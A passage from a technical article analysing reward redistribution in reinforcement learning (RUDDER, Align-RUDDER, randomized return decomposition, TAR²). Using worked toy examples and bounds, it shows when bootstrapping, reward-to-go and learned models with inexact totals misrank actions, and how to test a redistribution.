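$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[\text{new reward still to come} \mid h,a] = \tilde Q^\pi(s,a) - \Phi(h).$$

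An agent that stores one value per state averages $\Phi(h)$ over all histories that lead to the state, which gives an offset $\psi(s)$.

This offset is the same for every action in the state, but it depends on the policy that gathered the data. Both facts follow from a formula that Arjona-Medina and colleagues derive with Bayes' rule. With $s^-$ and $a^-$ for the previous state and action,

$$p(s^-,a^- \mid s,a) = \frac{p(s \mid s^-,a^-)\,\pi(a \mid s)\,p(s^-,a^-)}{\pi(a \mid s)\,p(s)}.$$

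The probability of the current action cancels, but $p(s^-,a^-)$, how often the policy produces the previous state-action pair, remains. In M, the offset is 8.2 if the agent tries B and C equally often, but 5 if it tries C nine times as often as B.

The offset cancels when the agent compares two actions in M. But to compare A with B, a bootstrapping algorithm uses the values of X, M and W, which have different offsets. If those values are otherwise correct, the error in the value of an action is

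$$\mathbb{E}[\,\Phi(h') - \psi(s') \mid s,a\,],$$

where $h'$ is the history after the next transition. After B, the potential is 9, while the offsets are 8.2 in M and 1.8 in W. The error is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 7.2 = 1.44, exactly the difference between 10.44 and 9. It is zero whenever all histories that end in the same state have the same potential. This is the case for ordinary potential-based shaping, which is why shaping and bootstrapping work well together.

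### Adding the missing history

If the agent treats "M after B" and "M after C" as different states, their values are 1 and 9, and the values of "W after B" and "W after C" are −9 and −1. Bootstrapping then gives B a value of 9 + 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−9) = 9, no matter how often the agent has tried C. In general, a second-order Markov reward becomes Markov if the state includes the previous state-action pair. Arjona-Medina and colleagues call an MDP with such extra information "state-enriched" and show that enrichment doesn't change the optimal action values or policies.

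The drawback is a larger table to fill. With 100 states and 4 actions, each state can follow up to 400 state-action pairs, so the table may have to cover as many as 40,000 states instead of 100. It grows further when rewards depend on more of the past. In Align-RUDDER, for example, each reward depends on the whole sequence so far, and Patil and colleagues note that they cannot guarantee a Markov reward.

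The formula for the reward still to come depends on the history only through $\Phi(h)$, so this single number can replace the history. In a task that originally gave all its reward at the end, $\Phi(h)$ is the sum of the redistributed rewards so far, which is 9 after B and 1 after C. An agent that sees both the state and $\Phi(h)$ has enough information to bootstrap correctly, even if individual rewards depend on the distant past. However, if a network assigns the rewards, retraining it changes these sums.

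For second-order Markov rewards there is also a way to bootstrap without enlarging the state. Arjona-Medina and colleagues estimate the expected future reward $\kappa$ separately, with the update target

$$R_{t+2} + \kappa(s_{t+1},a_{t+1})$$

for the pair $(s_t,a_t)$. The reward in this target is the one for the next step, which depends on the current pair. The agent therefore records each correction under the action that led to it. After B, it averages rewards of 1 and −9 in the ratio of nine to one and gets a $\kappa$ of 0. Adding the immediate reward of 9 gives the right value.

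They point out that the reward and the next estimate in this target must be "drawn together", meaning that they come from the same episode. They then argue that the same condition justifies Q-learning with redistributed rewards, but the three-action example shows that it does not. Each update in that example can use a reward and a next state from the same episode, and the value of B still converges to 10.44. The condition is enough for $\kappa$ because of which reward the target contains, but only if the rewards are second-order Markov.

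Eligibility traces and generalized advantage estimation reduce the problem by mixing bootstrapped values with actual later rewards. In the example, putting weight $\lambda$ on the actual rewards gives B a value of $(1-\lambda) \times 10.44 + \lambda \times 9$. This is below 10 for any $\lambda$ above about 0.31, and it is 9.14 at the common setting of 0.9. The mixing may help explain why, in the Trace-Back experiment, the RUDDER version that used Q-learning with traces ($\lambda = 0.9$) learned about as fast as the other RUDDER version. The safe range of $\lambda$ differs between tasks and cannot be known in advance.

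### Rewards that depend on the future

A program that assigns rewards after an episode ends can use everything that happened in it. Suppose an agent makes two decisions. A good first decision adds 6 to the return, and a good second one adds 4. The program rewards the first decision with twice the return and the second with the negative of the return.

| Decisions | Return | First reward | Second reward |
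|---|---|---|---|
| Good, good | 10 | 20 | −10 |
| Good, bad | 6 | 12 | −6 |
| Bad, good | 4 | 8 | −4 |
| Bad, bad | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The rewards in each episode still add up to the correct return. But many algorithms evaluate an action by its reward-to-go, the sum of rewards from that step onward. For the second decision, the reward-to-go is minus the return. After a good first decision, it is −10 for a good second decision and −6 for a bad one, so the agent learns to make the bad one. The reward-to-go of the first decision is the full return, so the agent learns that decision correctly and earns 6 instead of 10. It would earn 10 if it evaluated both decisions by the full return.

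Adding the history to the state does not solve this problem. An agent that remembers its first decision can learn the values −10 and −6 perfectly, but the wrong action still has the higher value.

### Where reward-to-go needs causality

Reward-to-go is standard in policy-gradient methods, which adjust the parameters $\theta$ of a policy directly to raise its expected return. To see which way to adjust them, we differentiate the probability of each episode. The derivative of a probability is the probability times the derivative of its logarithm, and the logarithm turns the product of transition and action probabilities into a sum. Only the action probabilities depend on $\theta$, so

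$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[G] = \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_j \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_j \mid s_j)\; G\Bigr].$$

Each term makes the action at step $j$ more likely in proportion to the return $G$ of the whole episode. Textbooks usually go on to say that an action cannot affect earlier rewards, and replace $G$ with the reward-to-go. Siboni (2026), in *On the "Causality" Step in Policy Gradient Derivations*, works out exactly where the earlier rewards disappear. Take a reward $r_t$ from a step before $j$, and fix everything that happened up to state $s_j$. Then

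$$\mathbb{E}[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_j \mid s_j)\,r_t \mid \text{past}, s_j] = r_t \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s_j)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s_j) = r_t\,\nabla_\theta \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s_j) = 0.$$

The first step needs causality because we can move $r_t$ outside the average over actions only if it does not depend on the action $a_j$ or on anything after it. The last step holds because the probabilities of all actions always add up to 1.

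In the two-decision example, the first reward is $2G$, which depends on the second decision. For that decision, the first reward contributes twice the correct gradient and the second reward contributes minus the correct gradient, so their sum is correct. Dropping the first reward reverses the gradient's sign.

Siboni also gives a derivation in which the earlier rewards never appear. It averages each reward only over the part of the episode up to that reward, so later actions do not enter the average. Causality must hold from the first line, because each reward has to be a function of that part of the episode alone.

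Siboni assumes that a reward depends on the current state and action, but the cancellation works for any reward that the agent's next action cannot change, including one that depends on the distant past or the next state. Look-ahead advice makes the reward depend on the next action, so it gives the wrong ranking unless the agent adds the potential back.

If the redistribution is causal, it changes the reward-to-go only by subtracting $\Phi(h)$. This amount is known before the agent acts, so by the same argument, subtracting it does not change the expected gradient. It acts as a baseline, a number that policy-gradient methods subtract to reduce noise. In M, for example, the original reward-to-go is always 10. After the redistribution it is usually 1 and sometimes 9, so its mean square falls from 100 to 9, which makes the gradient estimates less noisy.

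Redistributing the reward doesn't help an algorithm that learns the first action from its reward-to-go, because that is still the whole return. To benefit from a reward moved to the first step, the algorithm has to ignore the later rewards or replace them with an estimate.

### Attribution methods and even spreading

The same test applies to methods that use the whole episode to explain a network's prediction. Integrated gradients starts from a neutral input, usually all zeros, and gradually changes it to the actual one. Each part of the input gets credit for the changes it causes in the prediction along the way. These credits add up to the difference between the predictions for the actual and neutral inputs, so they seem well suited to redistributing a return.

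Suppose an agent first decides whether to pick up a key, and then whether to travel to a treasure room. Travelling reduces the return by 6. The treasure adds 10, but the agent can reach it only with the key. With $x = 1$ for taking the key and $y = 1$ for travelling, the return is $10xy - 6y$. Assume the network has learned this formula exactly.

If the agent takes the key and travels, both inputs rise from 0 to 1 together. Along this path the effect of $x$ averages 5, and the effect of $y$ averages 5 − 6 = −1. The agent therefore gets 5 for the key and −1 for travelling, which add up to its return of 4. If it takes the key and stays, it gets 0 for both. An agent that has the key and maximizes reward-to-go will therefore stay, because 0 is more than −1, although travelling would raise its return from 0 to 4. This happens because reward-to-go leaves out the reward for the key, which is 5 if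 the agent later travels and 0 if it stays.

Using the differences between successive predictions as rewards avoids this problem. If the current policy travels half the time, the expected return after taking the key is 2. Travelling then earns 4 − 2 = 2 and staying earns 0 − 2 = −2, so travelling is correctly ranked above staying.

Arjona-Medina and colleagues object to the other methods because of their variance, and suggest treating a reward that depends on the future as a random reward. This is reasonable for the action that receives the reward, since later events are still random at that point. It is wrong for a later action that affects the reward, because the algorithm no longer counts that reward by then. Layer-wise relevance propagation needs the same check. One way is to change a later action in a recorded episode, rerun the attribution and see whether any earlier reward changes.

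Spreading the return evenly over all steps is also non-causal, since every reward depends on how the episode ends. If all episodes have $T$ steps, the reward-to-go at step $j$ is $(T-j+1)/T$ times the return. This fraction is the same for every action at that step, so their ranking doesn't change. However, the signal weakens towards the end. In a ten-step episode, the reward-to-go at the last step is a tenth of the return.

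The weaker signal can matter if the policy cannot tell steps apart. Suppose the same state occurs at steps 1 and 10, and going left is better by 1 at step 1, while going right is better by 2 at step 10. An agent that must make the same choice at both steps should go right. But with even spreading, the advantage at step 10 counts as only 0.2, so the agent learns to go left.

When episodes differ in length, reward-to-go can rank actions in the opposite order from their returns, even at the same step. If the agent's second action ends the episode with a return of 10, each of the two steps gets a reward of 5, so the reward-to-go from the second step is 5. If the episode instead continues for eight more steps and ends with a return of 8, each step gets 0.8, and the reward-to-go from the second step is 9 × 0.8 = 7.2. The agent therefore learns to prefer the longer episode, although its return is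 lower.

Some of RUDDER's experiments combine both approaches. The network's predictions determine most of each reward, and the program divides the rest of the return evenly over the steps. If the network misses an action at step 90 of 100 that adds 10 to the return, each step receives 0.1 of that 10. Only 11 steps come at or after the action, so its reward-to-go includes 1.1 of the 10. Adding the whole remainder to the final reward would keep the redistribution causal and give the action full credit.

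### Matching the algorithm to the redistribution

The table shows which algorithms rank actions correctly, given unlimited data, no discount and a redistribution that preserves every episode's total.

| What the algorithm uses | Ordinary shaping | Causal rewards that depend on the past | Rewards that depend on later actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole return | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reward-to-go | Yes | Yes | Not in general |
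| One-step bootstrapping from the current state | Yes | Not in general | Not in general |
| Bootstrapping with a critic that sees the history | Yes | Yes | Not in general |
| Immediate reward alone | If no future reward is expected | If no future reward is expected | Not in general |

A critic is a network that estimates values for a policy-gradient method. The fourth row requires the critic to recover everything about the past that affects future rewards. A critic with memory may still fail to do this, because it has to learn what to remember. If the method uses the critic only as a baseline, poor estimates add noise to the gradient but do not change its expected value.

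Using whole returns is always safe, but it discards the benefit of moving the reward. At the other extreme, if the redistribution is optimal, the agent only needs to learn the average immediate reward of each action in each state, which Arjona-Medina and colleagues describe as a contextual bandit problem. A softmax policy, which gives each action a probability proportional to the exponential of its value, can use these averages directly because the offset $\psi(s)$ cancels.

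If the redistribution is not optimal, the immediate reward can be misleading. Suppose the scheme based on action values gives A only 5 at the first step and the other 5 at the end, and treats B and C as before. The immediate rewards are now 5, 9 and 1, so the agent picks B. Arjona-Medina and colleagues also propose a compromise that adds later rewards with a weight that is multiplied by $\lambda$ at each step. A is then worth $5 + 5\lambda$ and B is still worth 9 on average, so the agent picks A only if $\lambda$ is above 0.8.

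PPO's row depends on its settings. With generalized advantage estimation at $\lambda = 1$, it uses reward-to-go and is safe with any causal redistribution. At lower $\lambda$ it partly bootstraps, so its critic needs the history. This matters for Align-RUDDER, because Patil and colleagues use PPO in their *Minecraft* experiments with rewards that can depend on the whole past. They also list Q-learning as an option, but it is riskier with such rewards unless the state includes the relevant history.

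### What the convergence proof covers

Even an algorithm that would rank actions correctly with exact estimates must first learn those estimates. *Convergence Proof for Actor-Critic Methods Applied to PPO and RUDDER* (Holzleitner, Gruber and colleagues, 2020) studies algorithms that train two networks at once, an actor that determines the policy and a critic that assigns credit. In RUDDER, the critic is the network that redistributes the reward. The paper proves that, under certain assumptions, the parameters of both networks converge with probability 1 to a local minimum of the two loss functions.

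The proof covers finite tasks with bounded rewards, no discounting and states that include the time. Each update uses one complete episode. The learning rates must fall to zero slowly enough that their sum is infinite, but fast enough that the sum of their squares is finite. The actor's rate has to fall faster than the critic's, so that the policy hardly changes while the critic learns. The actor and critic networks should not share weights, although the policy network in RUDDER's Atari experiments also predicts values.

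The assumptions about the loss functions are harder to satisfy. The losses must have at least three continuous derivatives. For any fixed policy, the critic's loss must have only isolated local minima, with no saddle points or flat regions. Neural networks generally do not meet this condition everywhere, so Holzleitner and colleagues restrict the analysis to a neighbourhood of the starting point with a single minimum. They argue that regularization can keep training inside that neighbourhood, but acknowledge that a rigorous argument would need a closer analysis of gradient descent.

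The limit need not be a global optimum, so the proof does not imply convergence to an optimal policy. The paper cites the unproven conjecture that large networks rarely end up in poor local minima. It also shows that a softmax policy can reach an optimal policy without becoming completely deterministic, provided that optimal policy is the local minimum that training approaches. How close to deterministic it must become depends on the task and is unknown in advance.

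The PPO analysis uses a smooth variant whose policy loss is minus the expected return, plus a penalty that fades during training. A global minimum of the final loss would therefore be an optimal policy. However, the update uses the critic's estimates in place of the true action values, so it follows the gradient of the expected return only if those estimates are accurate. The derivation also assumes that each reward depends only on the current state and action, so the result does not cover PPO with history-dependent redistributed rewards, the combination used in both the Atari and the *Minecraft* experiments.

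The RUDDER result covers a version that learns from immediate rewards alone. Its policy loss measures how well the estimated action values match the average immediate redistributed reward, using episodes from a fixed policy. Even a global minimum of this loss ranks the actions correctly only if the redistribution leaves no expected future reward that could change the ranking. In the three-action example, where the immediate rewards are 5, 9 and 1, the best-fitting estimates rank B first.

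Training the critic to zero loss does not rule this out. In this formulation, the critic's loss compares the return with a single prediction for the whole episode. A network could predict 0 until the last step and then predict the return from X, M or W. Its loss would be zero, but A, B and C would all get an immediate reward of 0. The estimates would fit these rewards perfectly, so both losses would be at their global minimum while the agent still picked among the three actions at random, earning about 6.67 per episode. The original RUDDER algorithm reduces this risk by training the network to predict the return at every step.

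## Keeping the total right when a learned model assigns the reward

The invariance theorem requires the redistribution to keep each episode's total reward unchanged. When a neural network assigns the rewards, its outputs do not add up to the return unless the designer enforces this. Some of the network's mistakes only slow learning, while others can change which policy is best.

### Misplaced reward and wrong totals

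A model may reward the wrong step but keep the total reward the same. In the three-action example, it could give 7 for the first step whatever the agent does, and then 3 or −7 at the end. This redistribution does not help the agent learn, but picking A is still optimal.

A wrong total is more serious because the theorem no longer applies. In the task with the key and the treasure room, travelling costs 6 and the treasure adds 10 if the agent has the key. Suppose a simple model gives each decision a reward that doesn't depend on the other decision. We fit the model by least squares, minimizing the average squared difference between its totals and the true returns, on data in which the four possible episodes are equally common. One best fit gives 2.5 for taking the key, −2.5 for leaving it, −1 for travelling and 0 for staying. The conservation error is the model's total minus the true return.

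| Decisions | True return | Model's total | Conservation error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key, travel | 4 | 2.5 − 1 = 1.5 | −2.5 |
| Key, stay | 0 | 2.5 + 0 = 2.5 | 2.5 |
| No key, travel | −6 | −2.5 − 1 = −3.5 | 2.5 |
| No key, stay | 0 | −2.5 + 0 = −2.5 | −2.5 |

Under the model's rewards, the best plan is to take the key and stay. An agent that follows this plan earns 0 when it could have earned 4. More data of the same kind would not help, because the key is useful only to an agent that travels, and two separate rewards cannot represent that dependence.

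### RUDDER's correction at the end

Arjona-Medina and colleagues repair the total with one extra reward after the last step. If $h_t$ is the model's reward for step $t$ and $\tilde G$ is the true return, the extra reward is

$$\tilde G - \sum_{t=0}^{T} h_t.$$

The rewards now add up to the return however inaccurate the model is, so the invariance proof still applies. In the key example, an agent that has the key gets an extra reward of 2.5 after travelling and −2.5 after staying. Its reward-to-go is therefore −1 + 2.5 = 1.5 for travelling and 0 − 2.5 = −2.5 for staying. The difference is 4, as in the original task.

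Their Theorem A6 shows that an optimal redistribution stays optimal after this correction. If the model's rewards are exact differences between action values, the correction contains only the noise in the original reward. That noise averages to zero, so the expected future reward is still zero at every step. The theorem does not cover a model with errors. In the key example, the correction after travelling with the key is always 2.5, which is a delayed reward the agent still has to learn about.

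A single episode is not enough to tell whether a correction comes from noise or from a model error. If a coin toss adds or subtracts 10 at the end of the three-action example, even a perfect model needs a correction of 10 or −10, which a designer could safely leave out. But a badly trained model could need corrections of the same size, and leaving those out would change the expected totals. Arjona-Medina and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot distinguish the two cases early in training. Averaging the correction over many episodes with the same states and actions would separate them, because only the noise would average out.

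Dividing the correction evenly over all steps, as some experiments do, also keeps the total exact, but early rewards then depend on the outcome, and reward-to-go at later steps misses the part of the correction assigned to earlier ones. In the key example, half of each correction goes to the first decision. For an agent that has the key, the reward-to-go is −1 + 1.25 = 0.25 for travelling and −1.25 for staying. Travelling still ranks higher, but the gap has shrunk from 4 to 1.5. If the penalty for travelling were 8 instead of 6, travelling would still be better than staying by 2, but its reward-to-go would be −1.75 against −1.25 for staying, so the agent would stay.

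The even split helps an algorithm that learns only from immediate rewards. If an untrained network predicts 0 throughout the three-action example, putting the correction at the end makes the first reward 0 for every action, so the algorithm learns nothing about the choice. With the even split, the first rewards average 5, 4.5 and 0.5 for A, B and C, which is the right order.

The other correction that Arjona-Medina and colleagues propose is based on the expected future reward $\kappa$. Its additions sum to zero, so it cannot fix a wrong total.

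### Fitting the total without enforcing it

Many later methods leave out the final correction and only train the model to match the return. Xiao and Jiao (2025), in *Likelihood Reward Redistribution*, give the usual loss for this:

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_\tau\Bigl[\bigl(\tilde G(\tau) - \sum_t r_\theta(s_t,a_t)\bigr)^2\Bigr].$$

Here $r_\theta(s,a)$ is the model's reward for a state and action, and the loss is the mean squared conservation error over stored episodes. If the loss is zero, the model's rewards add up to the right total in every stored episode. The simple model in the key example cannot get its loss below 6.25.

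Randomized return decomposition (RRD), which Zhizhou Ren and colleagues introduced in 2021, makes this loss easier to compute for long episodes. It estimates the total from a sample of steps instead of adding up the model's rewards for every step. Xiao and Jiao explain that the resulting loss includes a penalty for variance. The estimate depends on which steps RRD samples unless all the rewards are equal, so the penalty pushes the model towards giving every step the same reward.

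This pull can make the totals wrong even when the model could get them right. Consider two equally common two-step episodes that start with the same state and action but end in different states, one with a return of 10 and the other with a return of 0. The model could make both totals exact by giving 0 for the first step and 10 or 0 for the last. But suppose the program estimates the total by sampling one step and doubling its reward. Its estimate for the better episode is then 0 or 20, both far from 10. The loss is lowest when the model gives 2.5 for the first step and 5 or 0 for the last, which makes the totals 7.5 and 2.5. This loss is 12.5, while the best model with exact totals has a loss of 25. Sampling more of the steps weakens the effect.

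Xiao and Jiao write that RRD preserves the optimal policy. That follows from the invariance theorem if the fitted totals are exact, but the loss does not guarantee exact totals.

Their own method treats each step's reward as a random number from a normal distribution, with a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$ that depend on the state and action. To train the distribution for one step, the program draws rewards for all the other steps and subtracts them from the return. The remainder is the target for the step it left out. With $\delta$ for the difference between target and mean, the loss for that step is

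$$\log\sigma + \frac{\delta^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

Apart from the noise in the draws, $\delta$ is the negative of the episode's conservation error. Xiao and Jiao show that the method reduces to ordinary least squares if $\sigma$ is always 1 and the program adds no noise.

They also show that, for a given $\delta$, the loss is lowest when $\sigma = |\delta|$. The model can therefore reduce its loss by raising $\sigma$ instead of correcting the total. Suppose an episode's total is wrong by 20. With $\sigma = 1$, the loss is 200. Raising $\sigma$ to 20 lowers the loss to about 3.5 without changing the total, and makes the gradient that would correct the mean 400 times smaller. This is useful if the difference comes from a noisy reward, because the noise has less effect on the model's predictions. If it comes from a model error, training corrects that error much more slowly.

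Xiao and Jiao's results for the normal distribution concern this trade-off between accuracy and uncertainty, and none shows that the optimal policies stay the same. The method is meant to capture dependencies between steps, but each mean depends only on the current state and action. The method would therefore have the same problem with the key, unless the state records whether the agent has it.

AREL, Xiao and colleagues' method for teams, also fits the total without guaranteeing an exact match. For StarCraft, they blend in 20 percent of the original reward, which would reduce an error in the total from 10 to 8 but not remove it.

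Any of these methods could add RUDDER's final correction. AREL's rewards would remain causal, because a mask hides later time steps when the network assigns reward to an earlier one. However, the last reward would then depend on all the rewards the model assigned earlier. Xiao and Jiao train their agent with soft actor-critic, which bootstraps, so its value estimates would need the running total of assigned rewards as an extra input. A designer can avoid this by training a potential that is fixed at 0 at the start and end, since errors in the potential cancel.

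### Dividing the return into shares

Instead of predicting amounts, a model can predict what fraction of the return each step should get. Kapoor, Tessera and colleagues (2025), in *TAR²*, do this for teams of agents. Agent $i$ receives at step $t$ the reward

$$r_{i,t} = w^{\text{agent}}_{i,t}\; w^{\text{time}}_t\; \tilde G.$$

The time weights add up to 1 over the episode, and the agent weights add up to 1 at each step. The rewards across all agents and steps therefore add up to exactly the return, however badly the network assigns the weights.

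The weights cannot be negative, which limits which redistributions the scheme can produce. If an episode returns 0, every step gets a reward of 0. No set of weights can therefore reproduce the optimal redistribution in the three-action example, which gives 9 for picking B and subtracts 9 if the agent lands in W.

A more serious problem is that the redistributed rewards add up to the exact total only across the whole team. Each agent receives its own share, which may be larger in episodes that are worse for the team. Suppose an agent chooses between a plan that earns the team 10, of which the model gives this agent 20 percent, and a plan that earns the team 9, of which it gives this agent 80 percent. Kapoor and colleagues add the redistributed reward to the original one, so the agent's total is 10 + 2 = 12 for the first plan and 9 + 7.2 = 16.2 for the second, and it will choose the second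 even though the team earns less.

Their paper nevertheless claims to prove that the optimal policies stay the same. The proof assumes no discounting and treats the added reward as potential-based shaping, where the potential is the sum of the agent's redistributed rewards so far. But any reward is the difference between successive running totals, so the same argument would show that every bonus leaves the optimal policies unchanged, including the bonus of 2 for landing in M. The shaping theorem requires a potential that depends only on the state and cancels at the end of the episode. Here the potential depends on the return of the whole episode, and its final value is the agent's share of that return.

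The paper also claims that each agent's policy gradient keeps its direction, because the agent's total is the team's return times a factor between 0 and 1. This would be true if the factor were the same in every episode. With factors of 0.2 and 0.8, the two plans are worth 2 and 7.2 to the agent, and the gradient points towards the plan with the lower team return.

Giving every agent the sum of all the agents' rewards at each step would solve the problem, because each agent's redistributed total would equal the team's return. Adding the redistributed rewards to the original ones would only double every total.

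When Kapoor and colleagues removed the normalization on tasks from two environments, learning became unstable and ended in worse policies. This suggests that normalization helps, but not necessarily because it makes the total exact. Normalization also limits the size of each reward, and they suggest that unbounded predictions can destabilize training in AREL and a similar method.

### How much a wrong total can cost

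If the conservation error is small on every episode, the loss from following the new rewards is also small. Suppose an episode's expected total changes by at most $\varepsilon$, whatever the agent does. A policy's expected return is an average over episodes, so it also changes by at most $\varepsilon$. Let $\hat\pi$ be the best policy under the new rewards and $\pi^*$ the best under the original ones, with a tilde for original returns. Then

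$$\tilde v^{\hat\pi} \;\ge\; v^{\hat\pi} - \varepsilon \;\ge\; v^{\pi^*} - \varepsilon \;\ge\; \tilde v^{\pi^*} - 2\varepsilon.$$

The middle step holds because $\hat\pi$ is at least as good as $\pi^*$ under the new rewards. The other two steps each replace a new return with an original one, which changes the value by at most $\varepsilon$. The chosen policy therefore loses at most $2\varepsilon$. If training ends with a policy whose return under the new rewards is $\eta$ below the best, the loss is at most $2\varepsilon + \eta$.

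In the key example, $\varepsilon$ is 2.5, so the bound $2\varepsilon$ is 5, and the agent loses 4. The loss reaches $2\varepsilon$ only if, under the new rewards, the chosen policy's return is $\varepsilon$ too high and the best policy's return is $\varepsilon$ too low.

An error that is the same in all episodes doesn't change which policy is best, so we can tighten the bound from $2\varepsilon$ to the difference between the largest and smallest conservation errors. The bonus of 2 for landing in M has errors of 0 and 2. With $\varepsilon = 2$, the first bound is 4 and the tighter one is 2, while the agent actually loses 1.

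By the same argument, two policies keep their order if their original returns differ by more than $2\varepsilon$. The gap between A and B is 1, so any model with errors below 0.5 keeps A ahead of B. In a new task the gaps are unknown, so a designer can only decide how large a loss is acceptable and limit $\varepsilon$ to half of that.

### Why a low training loss is not enough

The bound requires a limit on the error in every episode the agent could produce, but training only measures the average error over episodes in the data. An episode that is rare in the data hardly affects this average, even though the agent can learn to produce it often.

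Suppose nearly all episodes in the data return 10, and the model gets their totals right. One episode in a thousand takes a different course and returns 0, but the model assigns it a total of 20. This mistake adds only 20²/1,000 = 0.4 to the mean squared error, so the root-mean-square error is about 0.63. If the agent can bring about such episodes deliberately, they are its best option under the new rewards, and it will earn an original reward of 0 per episode instead of 10. This shortfall compared with the best policy is called regret.

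How far the training loss limits the damage depends on how much more often the new policy produces an episode than the data did. If no episode becomes more than $K$ times as common, the mean squared error under the new policy is at most $K$ times the training loss. An average error can't exceed the root of the mean squared error, so

$$|v^\pi - \tilde v^\pi| \le \sqrt{K \times \text{training loss}}.$$

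In the example, a policy that always produces the rare episode has $K = 1{,}000$, and the formula gives $\sqrt{1{,}000 \times 0.4} = 20$, exactly the error. $K$ is usually much larger. If the data come from an agent that picks between two actions at random for 50 steps, any particular sequence of actions has a probability of about one in $10^{15}$. A policy that always follows one such sequence therefore has a $K$ of about $10^{15}$, and the training loss gives practically no guarantee about it. The model may still be accurate for that policy if it generalizes well, but this has to be tested.

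RUDDER's training procedure gives rare mistakes more weight. It stores episodes with unexpected rewards in a "lessons buffer" (Arjona-Medina et al.) and trains more often on those with larger prediction errors. Xiao and Jiao's loss instead gives badly fitted episodes less weight when it raises $\sigma$ for them. Noisy rewards also produce large errors, so RUDDER may train more often on episodes that are only noisy, and the buffer can contain only episodes the agent has already experienced.

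Retraining the model on new episodes helps with overrated behaviour. Once the agent produces the rare episode regularly, that episode's return of 0 appears in the data and the model can learn it. Retraining is less likely to correct the model's estimate for an underrated episode, because the agent avoids that episode and so gathers no data about it.

### A bound that shrinks with training

Sun and Ding (2026), in *Exploiting the Flexibility of LLM Inference for Frequency Regulation Service*, try to relate the loss from a learned redistribution to the length of training. Their agents schedule a computing cluster's work so that its power use follows a signal from the electricity grid. The agents make a decision every 50 milliseconds, but the signal changes only every two seconds, so each reward for following it covers 40 decisions. A neural network divides each reward among those decisions.

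They first apply the discounted version of the invariance theorem to each segment. If redistribution preserves every segment's discounted sum of rewards, it also preserves every policy's expected return.

For a network that only approximates these sums, Sun and Ding give the bound

$$|v^\pi - \tilde v^\pi| \le C\,N\,n^{-1/4},$$

where $N$ is the number of segments in an episode, $n$ is the number of training updates, and $C$ is the square root of the loss before training. The errors of the $N$ segments add up to at most $N$ times the root of the mean squared error. They then assume that the mean squared error falls at least as fast as $1/\sqrt n$, so its root falls as $n^{-1/4}$.

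Even if the assumption holds, the bound shrinks slowly, since halving it takes 16 times as many updates. Suppose an episode lasts five minutes, which is 150 segments, and the initial error is about 1 per segment. After a million updates, the bound is still 150/31.6, or about 4.7, and the loss from choosing the wrong policy could be twice that. With a discount, an earlier line of the proof gives a tighter bound, because errors in later segments count for less. At $\gamma = 0.99$, it would be about nine times smaller.

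Sun and Ding say that they assume the shrinking loss and do not derive it. The assumption rules out a model like the one in the key example, whose loss never falls below 6.25 however long it trains. It is more plausible for their own network, which receives the segment's total reward as an input and could match it by dividing it across the segment. However, this input also makes rewards within a segment depend on how the segment ends.

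The theorem is stated for any policy, but its proof also assumes, less obviously, that the loss shrinks on the segments of whatever episode the policy produces. Training reduces only the average loss on stored data. In the example with the rare episode, the training loss could fall to 0.4 while the error under the new policy stayed at 20.

Since the program has the true reward for each segment, it could make the sum exact and avoid both assumptions. It would subtract the network's discounted sum from the true one, divide the difference by $\gamma^{39}$ to offset the discount, and add the result to the reward at the segment's last step. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the division multiplies the difference by about 1.48.

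In simulations, redistribution raised the cluster's average score for following the signal from 0.799 to 0.926 under the scoring rule of the US grid operator PJM. The lowest score in any five-minute period rose from 0.739 to 0.910. These scores show that the method was useful, but they do not measure how well the network preserved the totals.

### Stored rewards from older versions of the model

Many algorithms store past steps and learn from them repeatedly. If the reward model keeps training, steps stored at different times can have rewards assigned by different versions of the model. Those rewards may not add up to an episode's original total, even if each version preserves that total when used alone.

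Suppose that, for an episode with A in the three-action example, an early version of the model gives 10 for the first step and 0 for the last, and a later version gives 0 for the first and 10 for the last. Both totals are 10, but if the agent learns the first step's reward from the early version and the last step's from the later one, A appears to be worth 20. If it learns the first step's reward from the later version and the last step's from the early one, A appears to be worth 0.

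Sun and Ding's algorithm could produce such mixtures. Each time it updates the network, it replaces the rewards only in the segments it has sampled, so the other segments keep their earlier rewards. Processing a whole segment at once prevents mixtures within that segment but not between segments.

Relabelling complete episodes is safer, but bootstrapping can still give wrong values. Suppose the data contain nine tries of C for every try of B. The stored episodes with B were labelled by a version of the model that assigns all the reward on landing, and those with C by a version that assigns it all at the end. After landing in M, the remaining reward is 0 in the episodes with B and 10 in those with C. The model version acts like a hidden part of the history, so the agent averages over the two kinds of episode, which are equally common in M, and estimates the value of M as 5. The value of B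 then comes out as 9 + 0.9 × 5 = 13.5, which makes B look better than A.

The simplest remedy is to store the original rewards and compute the new ones from the current model whenever the agent trains on an episode. If that is too slow, the program can periodically relabel the whole buffer with a frozen copy of the current model.

Overwriting the original rewards may also cause the next version of the model to learn to match the previous version's totals instead of the true returns. If each version adds an error of 0.5 in the same direction, the total is wrong by 5 after ten versions, although each version matches its training data to within 0.5. Keeping the original return with every episode prevents this.

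### Testing a learned redistribution

A test can start by logging the conservation error for every episode. The total should include the rewards that the learning algorithm receives after any scaling, clipping or blending, with the same discount that the algorithm uses. For a method with an exact correction, anything beyond rounding error indicates a bug. For a fitted method, the largest and smallest errors matter more than the average, because the difference between them limits the loss. If the original reward is noisy and the model predicts expected returns, the log will also contain that noise. Repeating the same actions in a simulator and averaging the errors can remove most of it.

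Detecting rarer mistakes reliably requires logging more episodes. If a type of episode occurs once in a thousand, a sample of 1,000 episodes has about a 37 percent chance of missing it, and a sample of 3,000 has about a 5 percent chance.

The next step is to run the same code on a process small enough to list every policy. With five states and three actions, for instance, there are 3⁵ = 243 policies that always pick the same action in the same state. For each one, the tester calculates the exact expected return under the original and the new rewards. The regret is the best original return minus the original return of the policy that ranks first under the new rewards. When the model's rewards depend on the past, the list should include policies with memory, since a wrong total may reward behaviour that only those policies can produce.

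The small process should include difficult cases, such as a reward that requires two separate decisions and a branch that rarely appears in the training data. The key example has only four possible episodes, and listing them is enough to show the simple model's mistake. Training an agent on the small process is also worthwhile, because problems with bootstrapping or reward-to-go don't show up in the list of returns.

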